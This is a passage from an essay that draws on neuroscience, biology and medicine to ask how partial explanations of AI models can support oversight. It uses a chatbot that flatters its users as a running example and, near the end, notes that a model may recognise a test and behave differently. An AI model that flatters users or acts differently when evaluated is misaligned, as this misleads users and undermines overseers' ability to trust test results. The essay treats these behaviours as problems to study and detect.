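Karl Friston's free-energy principle is far more ambitious. In a 2010 article, Friston asked whether it could be a unified theory of the brain. The principle starts from the idea that animals have to avoid surprising sensations to stay alive, as a fish has to avoid the sensation of being out of water. Calculating how surprising a sensation is would mean considering all its possible causes, which is usually too hard. But a brain could reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, the free energy F:

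F = D(q, p) − ln P(o)

P(o) is the probability of the sensation o according to the animal's model of the world, and −ln P(o) is the surprise. q is what the animal currently believes about the cause of the sensation, and p is what it would believe if it reasoned perfectly from its model. D measures the gap between q and p and is zero when they match.

Suppose an animal thinks there is a 90% chance of wind and a 10% chance of a predator. It then hears a rustle, which it expects 20% of the time in wind and 90% of the time with a predator. The overall probability of a rustle is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the surprise is 1.31. If the animal keeps its old beliefs, F is 1.46. If it raises the probability of a predator to one-third, as Bayes' rule requires, D falls to zero and F to 1.31. To reduce F further, the animal has to change what it senses, for example by moving somewhere quieter. Friston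 argued that perception, learning and action are all ways of reducing F.

Kitcher's view of explanation seems to favour such a theory, since one pattern of argument covers a great deal. But the pattern is not very stringent, because almost any behaviour can count as reducing F if we are free to choose the animal's model. Supporters answer that the principle is a piece of mathematics, and that experiments should test specific theories of brain processes built on it. In that case, much of the explanation comes from those specific theories.

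Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright's *Explanatory pluralism* (2017) tests the claim to unification on the brain's dopamine system. It reviews three leading hypotheses about what dopamine does: produce the pleasure of a reward, make an animal want the reward, or signal how far a reward differs from what the animal expected. In monkeys, dopamine neurons respond to unexpected juice, stop responding to it once a signal reliably predicts it, and become less active if the predicted juice doesn't come. This fits the hypothesis about expectations. But rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food while still showing facial signs of pleasure when they taste sugar, which fits the hypothesis about wanting.

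Colombo and Wright concluded that the evidence supports explanatory pluralism and that the grand claims for a single theory are unwarranted. They make a convincing case about what the theory has achieved, but they don't show that unification is impossible. Two of the hypotheses about dopamine could both be true, because one concerns what dopamine neurons signal and the other concerns what dopamine makes an animal do. This is a modest pluralism, since a later theory might still connect the two answers.

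### Two tests of component explanations

Neuroscientists often hope that better recordings will solve their problems. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, and recorded the activity of all 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games. They then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods, as if nobody knew how it worked.

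*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that removed each of a microprocessor's transistors in turn and checked whether three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. These transistors only perform simple operations that this game happened to need, so it would be misleading to call them the *Donkey Kong* transistors. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, but this revealed nothing useful about their function.

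Other methods picked up real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but none revealed how the chip processes information, which engineers explain in terms of instructions, registers, adders and logic gates. A brain is not a microprocessor, and good neuroscientists would choose simpler tasks than whole video games. Still, Jonas and Kording had complete data and perfect control, so they failed because they lacked the right concepts for grouping the transistors, not because they had poor access.

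Timothy Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network contains millions of weights. Those weights store what it has learned about many kinds of objects, and they may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording therefore argue that the network is much easier to understand through its architecture, objective and learning rule than through a list of its parts. They suggest that the same may be true of brains, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to learning and development.

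This is a strong argument for training explanations, but a short recipe can leave out what an overseer most needs to know. The same 100 lines produce different networks from different data. Even with the data included, people usually have to run the recipe to find out what it produces, as Wang and Murfet did with their bracket models. Lillicrap and Kording are probably right about how to understand networks in general, but finding out why a particular network fails on a particular input still requires looking inside it or testing it.

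### What carries over to AI

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that AI researchers too often "divide and conquer", matching a separate method to each situation that calls for an explanation. The results remain unconnected and don't show how the system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An input explanation can highlight the label, but it doesn't explain why the label influences the classification more than the fruit does. Researchers who studied the network found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

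Kästner and Crook recommend the coordinated strategies of the life sciences. Their example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and found some that seemed to detect curves. They traced the connections back to the input and found a circuit that builds curves from simpler lines, with about 50,000 parameters across five layers. To rule out the possibility that the neurons were detecting particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images in various colours. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same design, and its responses were very similar to the original's.

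Rebuilding the circuit is an unusually demanding test, and it avoids the mistake of the *Donkey Kong* transistors because the team had to say what each part contributes. But it explains only curve detection in the early layers, a small part of InceptionV1, and doesn't identify the training images that produced the circuit. Kästner and Crook want an understanding of the whole system. That would be a more complete component explanation, but it would still have to be joined to the data and training explanations.

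They concede that the work is slow and expensive, and that simpler methods are good enough for many purposes. They hope that findings will transfer between models, since networks that perform the same complex task efficiently may develop similar mechanisms. The clock and pizza dispute is a reason for caution, because establishing how similar the networks were took years, even for simple addition.

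One objection is that neuroscientists have used these strategies for decades and still don't understand the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that AI researchers have far better access to the systems they study. They know the architecture, the learning algorithm, the objective, the training data and every weight, at least for models they have built themselves. They can intervene on any part with perfect precision, and they can design models that are easier to study.

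These advantages remove several of the problems in the memory research. Probing, ablation and steering correspond roughly to recording from place cells, deleting the receptor gene and adding receptors, but an AI researcher can do all three on the same network and then restore it exactly. If an intervention might have unintended effects, the researcher can measure every activation it changes. Developers can also repeat a small model's training from the same starting point with one batch of data removed, whereas neuroscientists can't raise the same mouse again without one of its experiences.

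However, better access does not give researchers the right concepts. Jonas and Kording could also read every part of their chip and repeat any experiment. They could even have checked their conclusions against the engineers' account of the chip's design, whereas nobody has such an account of a trained language model.

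## How does biology join explanations from different fields?

Nobody has a designer's account of how an animal works either, so biologists have had to explain behaviour piecemeal, dividing the work by question as well as by level. One researcher studies what happens in a bird's brain as it sings, while another, often in a different field, studies what the bird heard when it was young. Craver's mosaic unity mostly links a mechanism to its parts, but joining these two researchers' findings means linking a mechanism to its history. Connecting a chatbot's attention heads with its training data would require the same kind of link.

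### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen set out four questions to ask about any behaviour. The song of the white-crowned sparrow shows how they differ, and each question has a rough equivalent for a chatbot that flatters its users.

| Question | The sparrow's song | The chatbot's flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? | Longer spring days raise the male's testosterone, and the brain regions that control song grow | Attention heads carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt |
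| Development: how did this individual acquire it? | A young male memorises songs he hears in his first months, then practises until he can match one | Developers trained the model on agreeable conversations and rewarded agreeable replies |
| Function: what does it do for survival and reproduction? | Song keeps rivals away and attracts mates | Users like the replies, so the company keeps the model |
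| Evolution: how did it arise over generations? | Songbirds probably inherited song learning from a common ancestor | Developers reused designs, data and outputs from earlier models |

Component explanations answer the question about mechanism, and so do input explanations, because mechanism includes whatever triggers the behaviour. Development covers both data and training explanations, because a biologist who studies song learning wants to know which songs a sparrow heard and how old it was when it heard them. None of the usual kinds of explanation in interpretability correspond to function or evolution.

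Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) applied all four questions to machines in *Machine behaviour*. According to the summary of their approach in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, the function of a machine's behaviour lies in the consequences that make such machines more or less common. If people return to a chatbot because it flatters them, its developer has a reason to build more like it. An overseer who knew every relevant attention head and training example could still miss this incentive, and the next model might flatter for the same reason.

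The questions are harder to separate for a chatbot than for a sparrow. A sparrow learns its song within a year, while natural selection works over many generations. Training a neural network does something like both, because it exposes the model to examples and keeps changes to the parameters because they reduce the loss, much as selection keeps variants that help an animal reproduce. The fact that agreeable replies earned more reward therefore explains both how the flattery developed and, in a sense, what it was for.

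Some biologists, including Paul Sherman (1988), argue that hypotheses compete only if they answer the same question. The philosopher of science Sandra Mitchell sees some truth in this, but warns in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003) that it can isolate researchers whose findings bear on each other. For example, Stephen Nowicki and colleagues proposed in 1998 that female songbirds prefer well-learned songs because males who went hungry as nestlings learn badly, so a good song indicates a healthy start in life. If this is right, explaining what the song is for requires knowing how it develops.

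### A theory that links two fields

Darden and Maull (1977), in *Interfield Theories*, examined how biologists have connected explanations from different fields, with heredity as their main example. Around 1900, geneticists bred plants and animals, counted the offspring with each trait, and inferred that parents pass on separate hereditary units, which we now call genes. Breeding experiments could not show where these units were. Cytologists, who study cells through microscopes, suspected that the hereditary material was in the chromosomes, but they had no way to connect a chromosome with individual traits.

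In 1903 and 1904, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri independently noticed that genes and chromosomes behave alike. Both come in pairs, for instance, and each egg or sperm receives one member of every pair. Sutton and Boveri proposed that genes are in or on chromosomes. Darden and Maull call this an interfield theory, one that explains how the things two fields study are related.

The theory led to new predictions in both fields. Breeding experiments had shown that traits from an animal's two parents get shuffled when it makes eggs or sperm, so the theory predicted that each pair of chromosomes separates independently of the others. Cytologists later confirmed this. According to Sutton, they had assumed that the chromosomes from each parent stay together as a set, which would let an animal with four pairs make only two kinds of egg. With independent separation, it can make 2⁴ = 16. Cytologists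 also knew that there are few chromosomes, while there seemed to be many genes. The theory therefore predicted that some genes share a chromosome and tend to pass to offspring together, and geneticists found such genes.

A later case shows how a theory from one field can guide an experiment in another. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when related sugars are present, but some mutants make them all the time. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained this with a repressor, a substance that blocks the enzymes' genes until one of the sugars binds to it. Their genetic experiments could not reveal what the repressor was made of. Biochemists isolated it in 1966 by looking for something that bound to these sugars, as the theory said the repressor would. It was a protein, and it was missing or defective in the mutants.

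Biologists did not derive one field from the other in either case. Geneticists kept breeding flies and cytologists kept using microscopes, though some researchers now did both. But these theories did unify some findings, since a single claim about the location of genes explained facts that the two fields had found separately. Friedman and Kitcher could count this as a small-scale success for their view.

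### Models that researchers join case by case

Mitchell doubts that explanations of complex behaviour can generally be unified in this way. Her main example is the division of labour in bee and ant colonies, where some workers forage while others feed the young or clean the nest. Some biologists explain it by its benefits to the colony, and others by a hormone whose level changes as workers age. *Self-organization and the evolution of division of labor* (Page and Mitchell, 1998) helped to develop another explanation, in which the division of labour emerges without central control as workers respond to shared information.

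The simplest models of this last kind give each worker a threshold θ for each task. If s measures how urgent the task is, the chance that an idle worker starts on it is

P = s^η / (s^η + θ^η)

where η determines how sharply the chance rises around the threshold. Suppose that η is 2 and the larvae's hunger has reached 10. A worker with a threshold of 5 starts feeding them with a probability of 100/125, or 80%, but one with a threshold of 20 does so with a probability of only 100/500, or 20%. Once the first worker has fed the larvae, their hunger falls and the second has even less reason to start. The first looks like a specialist, although nobody gave it the job.

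Mitchell's *Why integrative pluralism?* treats such models as idealisations. Each describes what one cause would do if nothing else interfered, so a threshold model and a hormone model do not contradict each other. Conflicts arise when biologists use them to explain a particular colony, where the causes interact. For example, the hormone might change a bee's thresholds as she ages. Biologists must then work out which causes are present and how they combine, and the answer may not transfer to another species. Honeybee colonies are genetically diverse, which could explain why workers have different thresholds. Most ant colonies have very little genetic diversity, so this explanation usually fails for them, even though they divide their labour similarly.

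Mitchell thinks there is one true integrated explanation for honeybees and another for leaf-cutting ants, but no robust theory that covers both. Mitchell and Dietrich (2006) defend the same position for biology more widely in *Integration without unification*. They point out that the study of molecular evolution undid an earlier attempt to unify evolutionary biology.

A later experiment, reported in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021), supports part of this view. The researchers tracked clonal raider ants in 120 small colonies. Some colonies had one type of worker, and others had equal numbers of two types that differed in genotype, age or body type. If the types differed only in their thresholds, mixing them should make their behaviour more different, because the more sensitive type would take over the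 work. Mixing body types had this effect, but mixing ages had no clear effect on the difference, and mixing genotypes made the ants behave more alike.

The researchers could reproduce all three results once they let the types differ in efficiency as well as in thresholds. Efficient workers have to do more work in a colony with inefficient ones than they would among their own kind, which brings the two types closer together. The amount of care the larvae demanded also mattered. One cause was therefore not enough, as Mitchell would expect. But the expanded model covers all three results with the same equations and different parameter values, so the explanation is more unified than the variety of results suggested. The researchers chose those values to fit the patterns and did not measure the ants' thresholds or efficiency, so the model shows only that these causes could be responsible.

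The explanations may also not all concern the same thing. Gordon (2015) argues in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* that "division of labour" is a misleading description, because there is little evidence that individual insects keep to one task. Small laboratory colonies of raider ants do show stable differences between workers, so whether the term fits may depend on the species. "Sycophancy" may similarly mislead interpretability researchers, because it covers behaviours that Vennemeyer and colleagues could strengthen or weaken separately.

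Adding detail can also make an explanation worse. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and Complexity Without Integration?*, give the example of bone fractures. Models at the scale of crystals and collagen give the same density for young and old people, with or without osteoporosis. The differences that explain why some people's bones break more easily appear at a larger scale, in the arrangement of compact bone and a spongy network of struts. Deulofeu and Suárez conclude that integration is not always the best strategy. Mitchell can accept this case because she allows scientists to choose the amount of detail that suits their purpose, but it counts against requiring every explanation to include every level.

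### As much unity as the problem needs

Brigandt's *Beyond Reduction and Pluralism* (2010) argues that the problem scientists want to solve determines which fields they need to connect, how they should connect them, and which field contributes most to the explanation. Brigandt's example is evolutionary novelty, the appearance of a structure with no counterpart in the animal's ancestors or elsewhere in its body. Feathers are one such structure. The turtle's shell is also puzzling, because a turtle's shoulder blades are inside its rib cage, whereas its ancestors' were outside.

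Population genetics can explain why a variant spreads once it exists, but explaining how an embryo came to produce it requires developmental biology. One hypothesis, from Gerd Müller, is that when natural selection changes one part of the body, it brings two embryonic tissues closer together as a side effect. If they get close enough, one may start to influence the other's growth, and a new structure may appear even though selection had not favoured it beforehand. Palaeontologists are needed to establish which intermediate forms existed, and anatomists to explain how the new parts worked together.

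Developmental biology is the most important field for this problem, but molecular genetics might be for another. Brigandt therefore rejects the idea that the field with the smallest units always gives the deepest explanation. The fields also don't need a lasting interfield theory, since researchers can connect a few concepts, methods or models for one problem and different ones for the next. Brigandt recommends finding as much unity as scientists need, rather than as much as possible, as Kitcher had recommended.

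This fits oversight well. The invented company could switch off the heads behind the flattery without knowing which data shaped them, but it needs to know that before it trains on new conversations. Brigandt's example is weaker evidence than the chromosome case, though. By his own account, biologists had no satisfactory explanation of any of the novelties he discusses, so his example shows only what they thought a solution would require, not that connecting the fields this way succeeds.

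### Causes that don't add up

In *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), the philosopher Helen Longino gave a more sceptical account of how fields relate. She compared several approaches to research on aggression and sexual orientation, including behaviour genetics, neurobiology and the study of social environments. It is tempting to think that each approach supplies part of the answer and that we can add the parts together. Longino's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

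1. Each approach measures some of the possible causes of a behaviour and ignores the others or treats them as constant.
2. The approaches divide up the possible causes differently.
3. Results can be added together only if they rest on the same division.
4. Therefore, the results of these approaches cannot simply be added together.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second premise matters. Behaviour geneticists often compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of their varying DNA. Suppose that aggression scores correlate at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.45 between fraternal twins. The standard formula attributes 2 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 50% of the variation to genes, 20% to the environment that twins share and 30% to everything else. Another team, without genetic data, finds that harsh parenting accounts for 20% of the variation.

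Adding this 20% to the geneticists' 50% would be a mistake, even if both figures are accurate, because the two teams divide the causes differently. If some children inherit a temperament that provokes harsh treatment, the genetic share already includes part of the effect of parenting. If parents treat one twin more harshly than the other, part of that effect is in the last 30%.

The argument against simply adding the explanations together is convincing. Longino drew the stronger conclusion that the plurality is permanent, because a new approach that measured more causes would also have to divide them up in some particular way. She is probably right about a complete account of human behaviour, but researchers can still link particular causes. In 2002 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues measured a gene variant and childhood maltreatment in the same group of men. Maltreatment was more strongly associated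 with antisocial behaviour in men with one version of the gene than in men with the other. Longino rightly regards this kind of research as one more partial approach, but it can show how two causes interact, which neither a twin study nor a study of parenting could show alone.

Attributions to components and to data have a similar problem. If one team finds that certain heads account for 60% of a chatbot's flattery and another finds that certain documents account for 50%, the two figures cannot be added to get 110%. The documents affect the replies by changing the parameters, including those of the heads, so the teams are partly measuring the same influence at two points. In the two-parameter model, too, the examples' shares and the parameters' shares were two ways of dividing the same output.

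Unlike researchers who study people, however, AI developers can sometimes put both divisions in one table. ExPLAIND does this, and in that case Longino's second premise is false. But the table's entries do not necessarily predict what would happen if someone removed an example, because adding causes works best, according to Mitchell, when they are independent, act on the same things and do so over similar periods. Training examples affect each other's later gradients, and they act during training, whereas heads act when someone types a prompt.

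An experiment that changes both causes can show how they overlap. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 60% of test conversations. Retraining it without a batch of data lowers this to 30%, switching off a group of heads in the original model lowers it to 20%, and doing both lowers it to 15%. The separate effects are 30 and 40 percentage points, but the joint effect is 45, less than their sum of 70. With the heads off, removing the batch lowers the rate by only 5 points, which suggests that the data affect flattery mostly through those heads. The developers would first have to check that the retrained model still uses the same heads for the same purpose.

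### When joining explanations worked

The chromosome theory and the discovery of the repressor shared three advantages. The fields were working on the same problem, their explanations connected at a specific point, and researchers could test the connection using evidence from both fields. For heredity, that point was the matching behaviour of genes and chromosomes. For the repressor, it was a substance that geneticists had described by its effects and biochemists could look for in a test tube.

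Where one of these is missing, explanations tend to stay separate. Deulofeu and Suárez describe two groups who study how stem cells renew themselves and turn into other types of cell. Experimenters look for the molecules involved so that they can manipulate them. Modellers look for general principles, using abstract networks that they do not match to the genes of any cell. Each group rejects the other's results as a poor explanation. The groups are working on different problems, and neither can test the other's claims without knowing which genes the networks represent. This separation seems less permanent than Deulofeu and Suárez suggest, since someone could try to match a network to real genes and check its predictions in living cells.

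In interpretability, Chen, Luo and Pan's study of induction heads meets all three conditions. The shared problem was how the heads form, the score for a head's function was the point of contact, and retraining was the test. The researchers lack a general claim, comparable to "genes are on chromosomes", from which they could predict how other heads form. The analysis of EuroLLM has a common unit for layers and training steps, but no experiment to test whether changing the data would change the layers as one would predict from the scores.

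These conditions come from only a few cases, and philosophers often choose famous successes. Some failed attempts may also have met all three conditions. A developer could still use the conditions to decide which explanations are worth joining. For the invented company, the next purchase of conversations is the shared problem, and the heads behind the flattery are the point of contact. The test would be to train a copy of the chatbot on a sample of the new data and see whether those heads become active again.

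## What has medicine learned from acting on partial explanations?

Doctors often have to act before researchers have combined their explanations, or even found any. Medicine therefore has a long record of decisions based on partial explanations. Some of these decisions saved many lives, and others killed people.

### Clean water before the bacterium

In the mid-nineteenth century, leading public health officials in London believed that cholera spread through the smell of sewage, but the physician John Snow believed that people caught it by swallowing harmful material. Snow (1856) explained in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* that the illness begins in the gut, so the material probably enters through the mouth, multiplies there and leaves in the patient's excreta. If the excreta reach the drinking water, one patient can infect a whole district.

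Competition between water companies gave Snow an unusually good test. In much of south London, two companies had laid pipes down the same streets, so neighbours often had different suppliers. Both served rich and poor. By 1854 the Lambeth Company had moved its intake up the Thames, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew from a polluted stretch. Snow found out which company supplied each house where someone had died of cholera. If the residents weren't sure, he could test the water for salt, because the polluted supply contained about 40 times as much.

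In the first four weeks of the epidemic, 286 of Southwark and Vauxhall's customers died, or 107 in every 100,000. Lambeth lost 14 customers, or 8 in every 100,000. In the last ten weeks, the polluted supply was only about five times as deadly as Lambeth's. This fits Snow's theory, because by then more people would have caught the disease from each other.

Snow therefore had strong evidence that sewage in the water spread cholera, but he did not know what the harmful material was. He didn't need to know this to support moving water intakes away from sewage, because the move would keep out whatever the sewage contained. The gap would have mattered to someone trying to make a vaccine.

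A wrong explanation did more damage than an incomplete one. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* recounts how officials who wanted to get rid of smells banned cesspits in towns and channelled waste straight into rivers. Official statistics also recorded the height of the land where people died, because bad air was thought to stay low, but didn't record their water supply until 1853.

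Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, argues that researchers should look for a mechanism but should not require one before accepting a cause. Snow's critics resisted his conclusion mainly because he had no mechanism they found plausible, although the death rates were convincing without one. Broadbent seems right about what justified the conclusion. But Snow also used his rough idea of the mechanism to decide which data to collect, and the officials had collected the wrong data because of theirs.

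### Drugs that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, but it is still uncertain why it works. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, gives the further examples of general anaesthetics and deep brain stimulation, which suppresses the tremors of Parkinson's disease.

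In these cases doctors knew that a treatment at a certain dose usually had a certain effect, but they did not know the steps in between. They could still use the treatments because they did not have to infer the benefit from those steps. Patients could feel aspirin's benefit within hours. Lithium's is harder to judge because moods also change without treatment, so doctors need to compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Without knowing the mechanism, doctors could not design a better drug on the same principle or work out in advance who would respond badly.

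### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people with many such beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats. They reasonably thought that the beats could set off a fatal rhythm, so suppressing them would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea on people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, but few or no symptoms. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried to find a drug that reduced each patient's extra beats, using encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checking the effect with a portable heart monitor. They found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients entered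 the main stage, in which the researchers randomly gave each of them the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

This design made the trial a very clean test of the mechanism. The researchers had already confirmed that the drug suppressed the extra beats in everyone they compared, so the remaining question was whether suppressing them prevented deaths. They were confident enough to plan a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for a benefit.

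In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 and 26 deaths after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
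| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an abnormal rhythm. Howick cites an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War, presumably counting only American soldiers.

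The mechanism was right about the extra beats but left out another effect of the drugs, which the researchers had not identified when they published the final results. Later analysis suggests that the drugs are dangerous when part of the heart is short of blood, a condition called ischaemia. Similar shares of the two groups had events that appeared to result from ischaemia, but these were fatal much more often in patients on the drugs. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after one type of heart attack, known as non-Q-wave, but by only 1.7 after the other type. This suggests that the drugs interact with ischaemia rather than with scars from the earlier attack.

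The researchers continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

Doctors then had a reliable result but no mechanism to explain it, which created a different problem. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the warning to people with other heart diseases, whom the trial had not studied. The warning does not seem to apply to some patients. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes 236 people who took flecainide for rhythm disorders that start outside the lower chambers. Over six years, they survived about as well as a comparison group from a research clinic. A trial shows that a drug harms the kind of people in the trial, but knowing why helps doctors judge who else is at risk.

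### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, proposed a general rule about such evidence. As Williamson (2019) restates it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, we normally need to establish two things before we can consider a causal claim established. The supposed cause A and effect B must be correlated, and some mechanism must link them that can account for the correlation. The correlation must also remain when we compare people who are alike in other relevant ways, C:

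P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C)

For example, the drug must change the chance of death even among patients of the same age with equally damaged hearts.

Correlation isn't enough because C may omit something nobody has thought of. Two large studies found more of certain cancers among the heaviest mobile phone users, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not consider the link established, partly because the evidence for a mechanism was weak. The agency at first had too little evidence from humans about aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs. Some years later it had hardly any more human evidence, but the evidence for a mechanism had become strong, and the agency accepted that the substance causes cancer.

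The arrhythmia trial supports the other half of the thesis, that a plausible mechanism isn't enough to establish causation either. For an AI model, behavioural tests are roughly like evidence of correlation, and explanations of its components are roughly like evidence of mechanism. On this view, an overseer who has only one of these kinds of evidence should be cautious about causal claims.

One objection is that people can die while doctors wait for a mechanism. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women in a Vienna hospital died of childbed fever when medical students disinfected their hands. Many doctors rejected the finding because they saw no plausible mechanism, and women went on dying. Williamson answers that people may act on a causal claim before establishing it if acting has little downside or waiting is dangerous. This is a good answer, but it means that we often can't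 decide when to act by using the thesis, even though we can use it to judge when to be confident in a causal claim.

Howick objects that trials alone have often been enough, as with deep brain stimulation. Williamson replies that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. He argues that many good trials can themselves provide this evidence if they find a large effect and rule out chance, bias and other explanations. Howick considers this circular, because the mechanism then adds nothing to the evidence from the trials.

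If trials can supply both kinds of evidence, the thesis is much easier to satisfy. It still has some force, because Williamson thinks trials rarely meet these conditions and strong evidence that no mechanism exists can count against a trial.

In 2000, Leonard Leibovici ran a deliberately absurd trial that illustrates this last point. He randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital years earlier into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one of them. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson says we should reject the result because no known mechanism lets a prayer affect the past. Howick would reject it even without that argument, because the effects were tiny and anyone who measures enough outcomes will find some differences by chance. Both reasons are good, but only Williamson's would still apply to a flawless trial.

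Having both kinds of evidence does not help much if both are weak. Studies of women who chose to take hormone replacement therapy found that they had less heart disease, and researchers had a plausible mechanism involving blood fats and clotting. In 2002 a randomised trial found more heart disease among women who took the hormones. There had been a warning sign in the earlier data, as Howick notes: women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones can hardly prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. (Some researchers think that the hormones do protect younger women, since many women in the trial were over 60.)

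Sometimes a well-understood mechanism makes a trial unnecessary. When newborn babies' lungs are too immature to supply enough oxygen, a machine can oxygenate their blood outside the body. Early studies suggested that this raised survival from about 20% to 80%, and doctors knew exactly how the machine worked. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the earlier evidence was already sufficient. Unlike the reasoning about extra heartbeats, that evidence included survival, the outcome that mattered.

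### Accuracy or explanation in medical AI

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's record to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Some critics wanted hospitals to avoid systems that nobody can explain, even if the alternatives were less accurate. London replied that medicine itself does not meet this standard, because doctors' explanations are often incomplete or wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. Doctors also adapt treatments to individual patients using judgements they cannot fully explain.

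London argued that where causal knowledge is this poor, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. A general preference for simpler but less accurate systems could leave diseases undiagnosed. But he did not think that good accuracy on one test justifies using a system for everything. Hospitals should test each system on data from varied settings and in trials against current practice, use it only for the task it was tested on, and retest it as conditions change.

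The hardest case for London's argument is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Its developers chose a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London answered that the network's predictions were correct under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use them to decide who needs care. This is true, but the developers had to notice what the network had learned about asthma before they could see the danger, so an explanation can show people what they need to test.

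Other philosophers have replied that a system benefits patients only through what doctors and patients do with its advice. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque system is right in 95%, and an explainable one is right in 92%. If doctors follow the opaque system in a random half of cases, they will be right 87.5% of the time. If they follow the explainable system in a random nine-tenths of cases, they will be right 90.8% of the time. London's own standard is a trial that measures patients' health, which would detect this difference. The reply is therefore mainly an objection to testing the system alone.

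In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch accept that doctors may have a duty to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. But they worry that a doctor who cannot understand the system's advice, however accurate, may be unable to give patients the reasons they need to make their own choices.

### Would the same safeguards work for an AI model?

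Doctors could act on partial knowledge most safely when they could test a treatment repeatedly, when later patients resembled earlier ones, and when any harm would be visible.

Repeated testing is easier with AI than with patients, because a developer can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times, then change one word and start again. But thousands of conversations with one model are more like thousands of measurements of one patient than a trial with thousands of patients. The developer can learn a lot about that model from them, but much less about the next one.

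New cases resemble old ones much less in AI than in medicine. Aspirin is the same substance every year, and human bodies change very slowly, so a good trial can guide doctors for decades. Retraining changes the model itself, as if the drug and the patient's body had both changed overnight. Some findings may survive, as Pandey's heads did in a Llama model, but the behaviour linked to them can still change. By London's standard, developers would have to repeat the important tests after every update. A component explanation could help them choose which tests to repeat first, if they checked that it still held.

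Users notice when a chatbot writes a program that crashes, much as patients notice when a painkiller fails. The harm from flattery is harder to notice, like the harm from the arrhythmia drugs. When a patient taking one of those drugs died, the doctor could not tell whether the drug was responsible, because such patients sometimes die anyway and the heart monitor had shown an improvement. Trial users similarly liked the flattering GPT-4o update. To detect this kind of harm, developers need a comparison group and a measure of what matters, such as whether users make worse decisions.

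Medical trials also rely on the heart being unable to detect a trial and change its response to a drug. AI developers cannot assume the same of a model, which may recognise a test and behave differently. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. Developers could instead compare two versions of a model in ordinary use, as Snow compared two water supplies in ordinary houses. This would give better evidence about common faults, but people would be exposed to those faults in the meantime, and a rare, catastrophic failure might not appear until it was too late to act.

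## When has a partial explanation of an AI model been enough?

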